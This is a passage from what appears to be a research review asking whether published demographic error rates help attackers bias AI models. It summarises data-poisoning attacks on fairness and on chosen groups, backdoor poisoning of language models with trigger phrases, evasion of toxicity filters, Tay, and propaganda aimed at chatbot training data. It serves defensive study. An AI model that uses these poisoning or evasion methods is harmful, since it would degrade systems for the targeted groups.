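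Most of the side effects were good. On questions with too little information, accuracy rose in 19 of the 27 combinations of model and untargeted attribute and fell in the other eight. Accuracy on questions about appearance fell in all three models. Two of the falls were less than one point, which is too small to matter. The significance tests for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, need checking because its results include a p-value of 1.611, and a p-value can't exceed 1.

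A developer can also change the prompts instead of the model. Zhong and colleagues rewrote prompts to remove signs of the user's race and gender, and took the majority answer over several rephrasings. On open-ended prompts, the largest difference between the answers to two groups fell from 0.28 to 0.22 on their scale. On the census task, majority voting reduced it from 0.16 to about 0.09. These figures measure how similar the answers are, so a model that became equally wrong for everyone would do well. A language model again imitated the groups, and rewriting prompts might remove something a real user meant to say.

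### Repairs and people in two groups at once

A repair can narrow the gap between men and women, or between races, while people in some combination of the two do worse. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how often this happens, using US census records instead of text. Tomar trained simple models to predict outcomes such as income and employment, then applied four repairs. In 31,154 cases, a repair narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. In 69.9% of these, either the gap between combined groups, such as Black women and White men, widened by at least a point, or accuracy for the worst-off combined group fell by at least half a point.

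Much of this could happen by chance. Tomar compared pairs of unrepaired models whose training runs differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of records. The run with the narrower race or sex gap did worse on its combined groups, by the same standard, 55.0% of the time. Paraschou and colleagues cite earlier work in which repairing ordinary classifiers for one attribute made them less fair on another in an average of 57.5% of scenarios. Without a comparison between reruns, nobody can tell how much of that figure the repairs caused.

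Nearly all the excess in Tomar's results came from *threshold optimisation*, which gives each group its own cutoff so that true and false positive rates match across groups. It met the definition of hidden harm in 94.2% of cases. The other three repairs together met it in 46.9%, a lower rate than for the reruns.

Threshold optimisation lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for the whole population and by the same amount for the worst-off combined group, rather than mainly moving harm onto one combined group. Tomar calls this *levelling down*. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the abuse aimed at one group and 70% of that aimed at another, with equal rates of false alarms. A new cutoff can't make the filter better at recognising abuse of the second group, so the only way to match both rates without more false alarms is to catch less abuse of the first group.

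Few developers would accept such a loss of accuracy. Threshold optimisation stayed within one point of the original model's accuracy in only 1.7% of cases. Among those 256 cases, the rate of hidden harm was 61.7% (95% interval 53.5% to 70.1%). That interval includes the rate for reruns.

One effect did exceed the variation between reruns. When threshold optimisation caused hidden harm, a different combined group became the worst off in 73.4% of cases, compared with 58.4% between reruns. If language models behave similarly, a list of weak groups could go out of date whenever a developer retrains the model, with or without a repair.

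## Experiments that use group weaknesses to attack a model

To test whether a list of weak groups helps an attacker, researchers could give some attackers the model's error rate for every group and others only the groups' names. They would then compare the damage each set of attackers does by altering the same amount of training data. None of the experiments below does exactly this. Most let an attacker choose a group and then measure how much bad data it takes to harm that group. A few also report how accurate the model was for the group beforehand, and those results are the most relevant to the concern He and colleagues raised.

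### Widening the gap between two groups

In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) tried to make simple classifiers favour one group over another without losing much accuracy. Their main dataset was COMPAS, the records of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which show whether police rearrested each person within two years. The attack aimed to lower the ratio

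$$D=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid\text{unprivileged group})}{P(\hat Y=1\mid\text{privileged group})}$$

where Ŷ = 1 is a favourable prediction. A US rule of thumb for employers treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

Solans and colleagues gave one attacker full knowledge of the model and its training data. A second attacker had only other data from the same source, and designed the attack against a substitute model trained on that data. Both attackers widened the gap between the groups and affected accuracy less. The second attack became erratic once bad records exceeded about 20% of the data, and accuracy then fell enough for a developer to notice easily. Bad records designed against one type of classifier also worked on several others, though they had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

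One experiment used ten kinds of artificial dataset with different degrees of separation between the groups. The attack did more harm where the separation was already large, so an existing disparity may make a model easier to bias. But the attacker followed the same procedure every time, so the extra harm didn't depend on their knowing about the disparity.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, tested two attacks on COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected characteristic. They added bad records equal to 10% to 100% of the clean data. One attack strengthened the statistical link between a person's gender and the model's decision, and had a setting for balancing damage to fairness against damage to accuracy. The other, called *anchoring*, placed mislabelled records close to real ones from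 the same group. The first attack widened the gender gaps most, while anchoring usually did less harm to accuracy.

Both papers also tested an older attack meant only to lower accuracy, and it had much less effect on the gap between groups. An attacker who wants to harm a group therefore gains a lot by targeting it. To do so, the attacker only needs to know who belongs to the group, which doesn't require error analysis.

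### Why accuracy can stay high while a gap grows

Errors in a small group barely affect the average, as in the earlier example of comments about a religion. But a gap can also grow between two large groups if the attack changes the direction of the model's mistakes but not their number.

Suppose a lender's model judges 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group would repay a loan. In each group, the model approves 40 of the 50 good applicants and 10 of the 50 bad ones. It makes 20 mistakes per group, so it is 80% accurate for both, and it approves 50 men and 50 women. After poisoning, the model approves all 50 good male applicants and 20 bad ones, but only 30 good female applicants and no bad ones. It still makes 20 mistakes per group, so its accuracy is unchanged, but it now approves 70 men and 30 women.

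A developer who compared only accuracy for men and women would see no change. Solans and colleagues found this pattern of errors on COMPAS, where their attacks generally made wrongly unfavourable predictions more common for the unprivileged group and wrongly favourable ones more common for the privileged group.

This can't go on forever. Once every mistake in a group points the same way, the attacker can widen the gap further only by adding mistakes. The widest possible gap belongs to a model that says yes to everyone in one group and no to everyone in the other. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, prove that enough bad data will push one simple type of classifier, naive Bayes, all the way to this point. Their version of the COMPAS training data has 1,095 people in the favoured group, 65.48% of them with a favourable true outcome, and 4,676 people in the other group, 47.39% of them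 with an unfavourable one. A model that decided by group alone would have an accuracy of

$$\frac{1095\times 0.6548+4676\times 0.4739}{5771}\approx 51\%$$

which is about as good as tossing a coin. The same calculation gives 59% for their drug-use data and 62% for their credit data.

### The price of a very large gap

Chan and Tong tested their own attack on four types of classifier and the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues. Their attacker can see the training data and add up to as many records as it already contains. They measured the gap between groups as

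$$\text{EOD}=\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,S=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,S=0)\big|$$

S marks the group and Y is the right answer, so EOD is the larger of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, for logistic regression, a common classifier, when the attacker doubled the size of the dataset. It compares the paper's attack with anchoring around randomly chosen people.

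| Data | Anchoring: gap | Anchoring: accuracy | Chan and Tong: gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | +37.0 | −6.5 | +82.8 | −23.5 |
| Drug use | +43.9 | −14.5 | +83.4 | −24.4 |
| COMPAS | +66.5 | −13.4 | +77.0 | −28.1 |

At this dose, the attack uses more than a small fraction of bad data and does not preserve performance, contrary to the description in the paper's summary. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The combination with the smallest loss (4.4 points) also had the smallest increase in the gap (15.9 points). Some of the losses look too large to be right. Naive Bayes lost 41.9 points on COMPAS. If it ended near the 51% calculated above, it would have started at about 93%, but classifiers usually score well under 75% on those records. Even if the true losses were half as large, most developers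 would investigate before using the model.

In Chan and Tong's attack, the attacker uses a substitute model to find people who don't yet get the unfair treatment the attacker wants, then concentrates the bad records on people like them. This generally did more harm than choosing people by their true outcomes. However, it targets members of the disfavoured group whom the model still treats well, rather than those it already fails, so a list of the model's existing errors against that group would lead the attacker to the wrong people.

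They also tested a second form of anchoring, in which the attacker picks the person with the most similar neighbours instead of a random one. For logistic regression on COMPAS, this version widened the gap by 36.7 points, compared with 66.5 for the random version. The random version had an advantage because the attacker could generate 100 sets of bad records, test them on a substitute model and keep the most harmful. When the attacker instead kept the set that best preserved accuracy, the two versions did about equally well.

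### Attacks on one chosen group

An attacker may want a model to fail one group without helping another. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, defined this kind of attack with two measures:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{target damage}&=\text{err}(f_p\mid\text{group})-\text{err}(f\mid\text{group})\\
\text{collateral damage}&=\text{err}(f_p\mid\text{everyone else})-\text{err}(f\mid\text{everyone else})
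\end{aligned}$$

Here f is the clean model, f_p is the poisoned model and err is the error rate on new examples. An attacker wants high target damage and almost no collateral damage.

Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who can't see the training data or the model's parameters, and can only add mislabelled examples. The attacker also has separate data from the same source, as much as the developer trains on. The researchers measured the strength of an attack relative to the size of the group, so a strength of 2 means two mislabelled examples for every original example in the group.

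They grouped people either by existing labels, such as race and age, or by clustering the internal vectors of a substitute network. The clustering was similar to that in many slice discovery tools, but it ignored the error rate. At strength 2, accuracy in the five worst-hit groups fell by the following average number of percentage points.

| Data | Groups chosen by label | Groups found by clustering |
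|---|---|---|
| US census records | 19.5 | 36.7 |
| Photographs of faces | 19.2 | 33.5 |

Clustering usually did better, though not on the photographs at strength 1, where the figures were 14.0 and 13.2. Its success also depended on how well the attacker could imitate the model. On a set of everyday photographs, clusters based on the raw images led to 18.7 points of damage, compared with 32.7 for clusters based on the network's last layer. With a larger network and a strength of 1, average damage was 61.6 points when the attacker's substitute had the same design as the real network, but 15.7 when the clusters came from a different kind of network.

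In a further test, the researchers found that inputs a model represents in similar ways are easier to attack together. They used an existing attack that tries to make a model misclassify 30 particular photographs by altering 1% of the training data. It succeeded on 7.2% of the photographs when they were random members of one class and on 13.4% when they came from a single cluster.

These results suggest that a poisoner benefits from the clusters a discovery tool finds, not from their error rates. A developer who publishes clusters based on a private model's internal vectors would reveal information that outsiders can otherwise only approximate. Publishing a table of error rates for Muslims, Christians and Jews would reveal much less.

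### Film reviews and demographic groups

Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a text classifier. They trained BERT on 12,500 film reviews to tell positive from negative, and it was 91.3% accurate. At strength 2, the worst-hit cluster lost 50.6 points of accuracy and the five worst lost an average of 30.3. Collateral damage never exceeded one point. The worst-hit clusters had about 130 reviews each, so the attacker added roughly 260, or 2% of the training data. The attack was much weaker when the developer retrained only the last part of the network, with the five worst clusters losing an average of 6.1 points.

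These figures are for the groups that turned out to be most vulnerable. To save time, the researchers tested only 30 clusters of reviews, and the ten worst affected lost an average of 20.6 points. An attacker who only wants to embarrass a company can test attacks on a substitute model and pick the easiest target. Someone who wants to harm one particular religion can't switch to an easier one, so the relevant figure for that attacker is the damage to a typical group.

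In the experiments on groups chosen by label, the attack on the census data reduced accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. On the photographs, where the task was to recognise a person's gender, it reduced accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 from 100% to 60%. This group proved the easiest to attack, although the model had made no mistakes on it before. The photograph result needs caution, because the largest loss in that experiment was exactly 40 points at all three attack strengths, which suggests that the group had only a handful of test photographs.

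The researchers expected groups on which a model has low confidence to be easier to attack. They could have tested this, because they sampled the film-review clusters at low, medium and high confidence, but they report only the worst results overall.

### Does a high error rate predict susceptibility?

There is a theoretical reason to think it does. Jagielski and colleagues analysed an idealised learner that gives every member of a group the same answer, whichever is most common among the group's training labels. Suppose a group has m training examples and the learner is wrong on a share e of them. Then m(1−e) labels support the current answer and me oppose it, so an attacker can reverse the answer by adding

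$$a>m(1-2e)$$

examples with the opposite label. For a group of 500 comments with an error rate of 30%, that is just over 200 bad examples. With an error rate of 3.7%, it is more than 460. If real models worked like this, published error rates would be a good guide for an attacker.

Real models don't treat groups so independently. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* measured the smallest amount of added data that made a linear classifier misclassify half of a group. It covered 2,736 groups in census data and 12,317 in artificial data. The group's initial accuracy, the model's initial loss on it and its size were all poor predictors of how much bad data the attack needed. Only one of the four quantities tested was strongly correlated with it:

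$$\Delta=L(h_{\text{target}};S_c)-L(h_{\text{clean}};S_c)$$

L is the total loss on the clean training data S_c, h_clean is the normal model, and h_target is the lowest-loss model the researchers could find that gets at least half of the group wrong. If Δ is small, a model can fail on the group and still fit the rest of the data. If Δ is large, the model would also have to get nearby examples wrong, which makes the attack harder. A group can therefore be close to the model's dividing line and have many errors, but still be hard to attack because of the examples around it.

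Attacks on very similar groups can require very different amounts of bad data. Two groups in the census data consisted of women who did clerical work, one in the family category "not in family" and the other in "unmarried". The groups were similar in size, and the classifier was right about everyone in both. Yet the attack on the first group needed bad data equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100 records, while the attack on the second needed 2%, or about 310.

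The study left out groups that the model already got wrong at least half the time, since an attacker wouldn't have to do anything to them. That removed 1,602 of the 4,338 census groups, and removing the weakest groups tends to hide any link between weakness and susceptibility. The study also found that almost every group was easy to attack when the whole classifier was inaccurate. The results are therefore evidence that error rates don't help an attacker choose among groups that a simple model handles moderately well. They provide less evidence about very weak groups, and no direct evidence about large language models.

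Ordinary error reports don't include Δ, but the interference score from He and colleagues' tool is similar. A low score means a developer can change the model's behaviour on one cluster without disturbing the rest, and a small Δ means roughly the same for an attacker. If interference scores also predict the effect of wrong labels, they may be the tool's most sensitive output.

### Attacks on comments about religion and race

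The experiments closest to the original worry used CivilComments, the collection of online comments tagged by identity. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on comments, census records and photographs of celebrities to test whether larger models are easier to attack. Their attacker knows which group to target and can reverse the labels on some of that group's training examples, but can't see the model. In the strongest attacks on the comments, the attacker reversed two thirds of the group's labels.

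One of the groups was harmless comments that mention Buddhists. The group had 314 comments, and the attacker had to change about 209 labels. The smallest of the four toxicity classifiers lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy on the group, but a larger one lost 82. A website that used the larger classifier would have started hiding most harmless comments that mention Buddhists, even though the classifier's overall accuracy would hardly have changed.

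Averaged over all 32 groups of comments, the damage at this strength was 45% greater in the largest classifier than in the smallest. Larger models can memorise more of what is peculiar to a group. This normally helps them with rare cases, but it also lets them learn a false rule about one group without changing their answers elsewhere. All four classifiers were small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the models companies use now.

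Group size also mattered. The smallest groups of comments lost an average of only 4 points, because the model didn't apply the false labels to new comments about the same people. The largest groups lost a lot in every classifier. Losses for mid-sized groups, such as the comments about Buddhists, varied most from one classifier to another.

He and colleagues worried about groups that are underrepresented in the data, and this result seems reassuring for the rarest of them. The reassurance is limited because an attacker who can only reverse existing labels has few to reverse in a small group. An attacker who can add new comments doesn't face that limit, and the experiment didn't test how adding many comments would affect a very small group.

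The attacks also did more damage on the census records, which state each person's sex and ethnicity, than on comments or photographs. Gupta and colleagues suspect that a model learns an attack on a group more easily when the data identifies the group explicitly. If so, comments that name a religion would be easier to poison than comments that refer to it in coded language.

### Missed pneumonia in chosen groups of patients

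*Hidden in Plain Sight* tested a more harmful error, in which an attacker tries to make a model miss pneumonia in one group of patients. The attacker can change the labels in a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays, but not the images. The study targeted 17 groups defined by sex, age or both. For each group, it changed between 5% and 100% of the positive labels to "no finding", in both the training data and the validation data that developers use to monitor training.

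Patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group, according to the study. Their images made up 6% of the training set. Before the attack, the model missed pneumonia less often in these patients than in patients overall. When the attack reversed half of their positive labels, their miss rate was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate. When it reversed three quarters, their miss rate was 5 points above the overall rate. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the model's overall performance didn't change significantly.

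So the attacker had to corrupt most of the group's positive labels just to make these patients slightly worse off than average. But by the halfway point the model had already become much worse for young patients, and a hospital that compared them with everyone else would have seen nothing wrong. To notice the decline, it would have had to compare them with the group's earlier results, or with results from the same model trained on clean labels.

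The study's "most vulnerable" age group was therefore one on which the model had done better than average. This result may come from the way the study measures vulnerability, which would make it weaker evidence against using error rates to choose a target than it looks. When women were the target, their score was 3.91 and the score for men was exactly −3.91. This symmetry suggests that the score depends only on whether a group does worse than average, not on how much worse. A group that already did worse than average before the attack would then score near zero, however badly the attack hurt it.

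Attacks on one group also harmed similar patients. Poisoning the labels of boys and young men under 20 harmed girls and young women of the same age, although an attack aimed at the young women had little effect on them. The groups in a model's internal representation don't have to match the groups people care about, so an attacker who doesn't know how the model represents them may harm a group they didn't target.

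### Poisoning large language models

An attacker can try to influence a chatbot by adding documents to the web text it learns from, or examples to the later training that teaches it how to answer. Most of the well-known experiments with this kind of attack, called poisoning, show that it is feasible and don't involve demographic bias.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents in the training text were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, which made up about 0.00016% of its training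 text.

This weakens the common reassurance that an attacker would have to control a meaningful share of the web, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a chatbot express hatred of a religion. If an attacker picks a phrase that almost never occurs elsewhere, no clean text contradicts the planted documents. The name of a large religion occurs in millions of ordinary documents, which counteract the planted ones, much as neighbouring examples protect a group in the census data. A small community that people rarely write about would have less of this protection. If that reasoning is right, an attacker would care more about how rare a group is in the training data than about the model's error rate on it.

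Two other experiments come closer to bias because they slant a model's answers about a chosen subject. Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, altered 52 training examples, 0.1% of the total, and raised the share of negative answers to questions about one politician from 0% to 40%. Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, altered *preference data*, which records which of two answers people like better. Developers use this data to shape a model's style and values. Bad examples equal to 1% to 5% of the data were enough to make a model mention a chosen subject and describe it in a chosen tone.

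An attacker could presumably choose an ethnic group instead of a politician, although the model's developer may have trained it much harder against ethnic slurs than against criticism of politicians. Neither experiment was designed to test whether subjects that a model already treats badly are easier to attack. The model gave no negative answers about the politician before the attack, so that attack didn't need an existing weakness.

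Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which larger language models were generally easier to poison, except for the Gemma 2 family of models. They add that those studies planted responses to a single trigger, so the results may not extend to attacks on whole groups of inputs.

### Getting abuse past a filter

In a test-time attack, a high error rate on hate against some group is exactly what the attacker is looking for.

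Hartmann and colleagues measured miss rates of 75.4% for Perspective and 35.5% for Google's service. At those rates, a troll who posted hateful statements like those they tested at random would need an average of 1.3 attempts (1/0.754) to get one past Perspective and 2.8 to get one past Google's service. Knowing the miss rates in advance would save the troll about one post. Only an attacker who posts on a very large scale, or who loses an account after each failure, would gain much from reading the audit first.

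Attackers can also disguise abuse that a filter would normally catch. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl et al., 2018) tested seven hate-speech detection models from earlier research. Small changes to spelling and spacing, or the addition of harmless words, fooled all of them to some degree. The attacker needed no access to the training data and no knowledge of which groups the filters handled badly, since the changes worked on hate speech in general. Newer filters based on large language models cope better with misspelt words, but an attacker whose method works regardless of the group targeted still doesn't need to know a filter's group weaknesses.

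Some researchers have automated the search for statements that a filter misjudges. Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) made part of the ToxiGen dataset this way, by having a language model write about 13 minority groups while a toxicity classifier steered it towards statements the classifier got wrong. Retraining classifiers on the dataset improved their performance on text written by people. A troll could use the same search to generate material. The search relies on the classifier's score for each sentence, so neither researchers nor trolls need to know beforehand which groups the classifier handles badly.

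### What laboratory attackers have that real ones may lack

The attackers in these experiments start with extensive data or access. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker as much data as the developer had, from the same source. Chan and Tong's attacker could see the whole training set and double its size. The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* could change the labels that developers use to monitor training. Some insiders have such access, but none of these studies estimated how many.

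The experiments also included no defences against the attack, except where researchers were testing one. A company might filter its data, have several people label each comment, or discard a model whose results look odd. It might also retrain the model a month later on new data, which would dilute the bad examples. An experiment that trains a model once and measures the damage can't show how long that damage would last in a product.

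The experiments also don't measure how hard an attack would be in practice. A researcher can change 209 labels in a fraction of a second because the file is on their own computer. Outside the laboratory, the same change might require a job at a labelling company, a stolen password or months of posting comments in the hope that someone collects them. The experiments measure only what happens after an attacker has made the change. They can't show how many people would try, how many would succeed, or whether someone who wanted to hurt a group would poison a model when insulting the group's members directly is much easier.

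## What happened after disparities were made public

Auditors have published disparities in commercial AI systems since at least 2018, so some of the effects are now visible. The best-documented repairs are in face analysis, and the evidence for language systems is patchier. There seems to be no public record of anyone using a published disparity to make a model more biased, though such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

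### Face analysis before and after Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two existing collections of faces, so the researchers built a more balanced one from portraits of members of parliament. The services misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

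The first audit, in May 2017, covered Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, which sells Face++. The companies received the results that December, and the public learned their names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second audit from August 2018, which ran the same photographs through new versions of the companies' systems and added Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rate between the worst and best of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

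| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | n/a | 8.7% | n/a | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | n/a | 6.6% | n/a | 22.5 points |

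Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in all five services. But even IBM, which improved least, cut its mistakes on the 271 photographs of these women from about 94 to 46, a change far too large to be due to chance. All three companies narrowed the gap without making their services less accurate overall, whereas the threshold optimisation that Tomar tested on census records reduced overall accuracy.

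### Did publication cause the repairs?

A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the follow-up doesn't prove the audit caused the improvement. Nobody ran the test on Amazon's and Kairos's systems in 2017, so their progress can't serve as a comparison. Face analysis was improving quickly at the time, and the three companies might have released better versions anyway.

Still, the audit probably had an effect. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and Microsoft described changes to its training data and testing. The two companies that the original audit did not cover had gaps in 2018 much like those the named companies had a year earlier. This is consistent with being named having led companies to improve, although two companies are a small comparison group.

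The improvements were also narrow. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones. Good results on the audit's photographs are weak evidence of performance on such tasks, and a company could also have tuned its service to similar photographs.

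On its own version of the benchmark, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured in the follow-up. IBM had counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. It also built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs, without the consent of the people in them. So the pressure to be more accurate for one group led to a privacy violation that affected many people, including members of that group.

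### Toxicity filters after the first audits

Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, found that its own toxicity classifier gave high scores to "I am a gay man". It published the problem in 2018 and then ran a public competition to reduce it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls this openness rare among commercial providers.

Making the disparities public didn't solve the problem. Later studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective still flagged too much LGBTQIA+ content, African American English and use of reclaimed slurs. One study also found a large gap between languages, with an abusive Hindi word scoring 0.10 and the same insult in English scoring 0.97.

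Jigsaw changed the filter in the meantime. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore about 99,000 short texts that it had scored by September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number above the threshold for "toxic" fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives 49%. Only 232 texts moved from harmless to toxic.

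Lowering all scores could make a filter look fairer to a particular group without making it better at telling harmless comments about that group from abusive ones. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about gay people and 10% of other harmless comments. If Jigsaw lowered all scores enough to halve both rates, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 5, but the filter would also miss more abuse. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't break their results down by group, so they can't show whether anything more than a general drop in scores occurred.

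Jigsaw retrained Perspective without labelling the versions or publishing a full list of changes, and it will close the service on 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to study the last version's disparities, but they can't rerun earlier versions to see when a disparity grew or shrank.

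Meanwhile, the known bias spread to other models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, a practice that Google and DeepMind have also reported. A filter that over-flags African American English removes too much of it, so the next model has less of the dialect to learn from. Developers made other systems worse for speakers of the dialect without anyone attacking those systems, even though the disparity was already public.

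### Violent stories about Muslims

One sequence of chatbot tests resembles a before-and-after comparison. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) asked GPT-3 to continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a". Most of the continuations were violent. Prompts about Christians had the next highest rate of violent continuations, at 15%.

OpenAI then used human ratings to train a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to produce less harmful text. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test with 1,200 continuations from InstructGPT. Few were violent, and the bias against Muslims was weak. They then replaced the word "Muslims" with invented full names common among Muslims, and did the same for other religions. Violent continuations became several times as common, and the bias against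 Muslims was clear again.

On prompts that named the religion, ChatGPT was many times more biased than InstructGPT. Its measured bias was still lower than GPT-3's in the original study, partly because Hemmatian and colleagues used a stricter definition of violence. So the improvement was mostly limited to the wording that the first study had tested, and much of it had disappeared by the next product.

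*Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) suggests another explanation for the improvement in InstructGPT, which is that its bias looked small because the model rarely wrote violent text about anyone. If a model writes violent continuations for 2% of prompts about Muslims and 1% of prompts about Christians, the gap is only one percentage point, but the rate for Muslims is still twice as high. Muslim users still benefit from fewer violent stories, whether one measures the gap or the ratio.

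Publication by outsiders may not have prompted the change. OpenAI's researchers had mentioned the association between Muslims and violence in 2020, before Abid and colleagues published, and the later training targeted harmful text in general. These models all date from 2020 to 2023, so the results don't show how current chatbots behave.

There is even less evidence about what happened in speech recognition. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) describes a 2020 audit of five major systems, in which the average word error rate was almost twice as high for African American speakers as for White speakers. Later studies have also found problems with African American speech. To learn whether publication helped, someone would need to run the original recordings through the same companies' current systems, as Raji and Buolamwini did with faces.

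### Where an attack would show up

Incident databases or threat reports might include an attack of the kind that He and colleagues feared. The largest recent study of incidents is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). It combines the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor of news reports, and counts 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, including 3,828 of malicious use.

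None of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues describe in detail involves an attacker who used a published disparity. But they were comparing incidents with companies' financial filings, and they sorted the incidents by type of harm, not by how attackers chose their targets. Someone would have to read the individual records to rule out such a case.

The threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 mostly describe people who used finished models for fraud, hacking or propaganda, rather than people who tampered with training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden manipulation of AI models, calls the poisoning of web-scale training data "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". This is a judgement about what attackers could do, not evidence of an attack guided by error rates for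 demographic groups.

The nearest real cases are the abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the more recent flood of propaganda websites.

### Tay, 2016

Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to adapt to the people it talked with, and released it on Twitter in March 2016. Users, some of them organising on the message board 4chan, soon got it to post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a specific vulnerability, but didn't explain what the vulnerability was.

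The attackers needed very little knowledge. They could see Tay's replies immediately and try something else, and they found that it would repeat a message if told to. No one had published an analysis of Tay's errors by group, and they picked their targets out of prejudice or for shock value.

Nobody measured how Tay wrote about different groups before and after the attack, so the size of any disparity is unknown, but its messages about Jews, Black people and women got worse. Some of those messages just repeated what users had typed, which requires no change in the model, and Microsoft never published enough detail to separate them from anything Tay had learned. Tay is good evidence that people will try to make a chatbot hateful when they have easy access to it, but not evidence about whether a list of the groups the model handled worst would have helped them.

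### Propaganda for chatbots to absorb

The Pravda network is a set of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

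A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) widely publicized the results.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less disinformation than NewsGuard did. They sent 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Both studies' figures can be right because they used different chatbots and prompts, and some of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a person who wanted to spread the claim.

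Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references they found to *data voids*, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the propaganda. It can then repeat an article that was never in its training data, in which case the false answer comes from search rather than poisoning. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the network's articles enter training data, but a count of false answers can't establish that. Lawfare also distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots from cases where chatbots happen to pick up widely copied falsehoods.

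The network's operators presumably knew that chatbots learn from web pages or search them, but there is no sign that they used error analysis. An attacker could look for a data void about a small minority as easily as one about a battle in Ukraine. An ordinary web search is enough to find one, because the weakness is in what people have written rather than in any one model.

Both tests counted false claims, many of them about Ukraine and its government. Neither compared how chatbots treat Ukrainians with how they treat other people, so they can't show whether a demographic disparity grew.

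In this case, publication helped a developer defend a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Pravda network domains from the training data of a language model for European languages, and cites the published investigations as the reason. The filter covers sites that had already been exposed, so it offers less protection against new ones.

### What the lack of known cases proves

How reassuring it is that no case has come to light depends on how likely a real one would be to become public. If attacks are independent and each has a chance d of becoming public, the probability that n of them all stay hidden is

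$$P(\text{no known cases})=(1-d)^n$$

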